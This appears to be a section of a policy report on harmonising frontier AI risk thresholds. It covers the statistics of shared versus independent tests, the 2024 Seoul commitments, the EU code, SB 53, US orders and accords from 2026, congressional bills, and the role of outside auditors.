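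A shared test could also lead every company to make the same mistake. Suppose three companies each have a dangerous model, and any one test has a 20% chance of missing the danger. If all three use the same test and it fails for all of them or none, there is a 20% chance that all three models look safe. If each company uses its own test and the errors are independent, that chance is 0.8%.

One unprotected model may be enough for an attacker, which weakens the apparent case for giving each model a different test. With separate tests, the chance that at least one of the three models wrongly passes is 49%, compared with 20% for the shared test. Variety would help much more if each model took all three tests, because the chance that any particular model wrongly passed them all would be 0.8%. So a shared test works best as a minimum, alongside other tests, some of them run by outsiders.

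Harmonisation could also stop companies from learning from one another's different approaches. If rules had bound every company to the same fixed tests, Anthropic could not have tried replacing its own tests with a broader argument about risk. Participants in the OECD's discussion, also published as *Risk Thresholds for Frontier AI*, warned against groupthink and against holding every kind of risk to the same standard when the evidence differs so much.

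These objections apply most strongly to a single threshold for all companies. It would stop a cautious company from acting earlier and would fit some models badly. Anterola and colleagues estimate that the same model could cause about 200 times as much harm with public access as with access limited to approved partners. A threshold that required the same safeguards in both cases would be too weak for public access or needlessly strict for approved partners.

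Vocabulary and measurement are the parts to harmonise first. Agreeing on terms takes little effort, and companies that measure capabilities the same way can still set different thresholds. A common floor is reasonable where a good test exists, as it does for some cyber abilities. In biology, a precise floor would imply more knowledge than anyone has.

### What have governments and companies agreed?

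Governments and companies have agreed more about having thresholds than about where to set them. At a summit in Seoul in 2024, 16 companies promised to set thresholds for intolerable risk. According to the Centre's *Risk Thresholds for Frontier AI*, the companies could define these by capabilities, risk estimates, safeguards or the way people would use the model.

| Effort | Is it binding? | Does it fix a shared capability threshold? |
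|---|---|---|
| Seoul commitments, 2024 | No | No, each company sets its own |
| EU code of practice | On companies that sign it | No, each company defines its own levels |
| California's SB 53 | Yes | No, each company follows its own framework |
| US testing programme, June 2026 order | No | Reportedly a classified one, for government testing |
| White House accord, September 2026 | No | No |
| Bills in Congress | Not yet law | Not at present |

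Anterola and colleagues think the EU code or a successor to SB 53 could eventually enforce a shared floor, but neither the code nor SB 53 does so now. California can penalise a company for breaking its own framework but not for choosing a weak threshold. Some of the missing measurement work is under way in Europe, where the research organisation FAR.AI leads a group studying how to estimate biological and similar risks for the EU AI Act.

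In June 2026, President Trump signed an order that set up early US government access to the models with the strongest cyber abilities. Tech Times' *Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models* (2026) reports that companies can choose whether to take part and that the government cannot block a release. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google welcomed the order, according to Fortune (2026).

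The resulting programme may contain the closest thing to a shared American capability threshold. Goryachev (2026) writes in *The White House AI Framework Is Voluntary*, a post on a personal blog, that the programme uses a classified threshold. Secrecy might make it harder for companies to design models that stay just below the threshold. But the public can't compare it with the companies' own thresholds, so it would do little for accountability.

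The White House accord is less of a common minimum standard than it sounds. SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic signed it in September and agreed on deadlines in December. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) lists the deadlines. By 31 December 2026, each company should form a team to monitor model safety, hire an outside auditor and announce a plan for technical safety controls. By 31 January 2027, it should have "minimum internal standards" for those controls and aim to have an independent board committee meet to review compliance.

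Because the minimums are internal, each company will have its own, and none of the published commitments specifies what a model must be able to do before stronger safeguards apply. The plans may still bring the companies closer together. CFi.CN's *特朗普AI任务组设年底大限 六巨头须聘外部审计师* (2026), a short Chinese news item, reports that they will cover cybersecurity and biosecurity, so outsiders may be able to compare how the six companies approach the same dangers.

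The accord could also become stricter. Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* says the White House is considering whether to turn the commitments into binding rules. However, *White House unveils 'super intelligence' executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026) reports that the vice president praised working with AI companies instead of regulating them.

Proposals in Congress go further. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Transformer, 2026) describes three major ones, none of which had become law by 4 December. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government evaluate models and block dangerous ones. Officials would need some way to decide which models are dangerous, so a shared threshold could follow.

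Until then, much depends on the auditors. Stan notes that the accord sets no deadline for them to finish their work. In Federal News Network's *I audit tech companies for a living* (2026), an auditor argues that without rules for audits, careful auditors will lose work to careless ones. Auditors have an interest in such rules, but the problem is real. If each auditor checks a company only against that company's own standards, two companies can both pass even though one would fail the other's audit.
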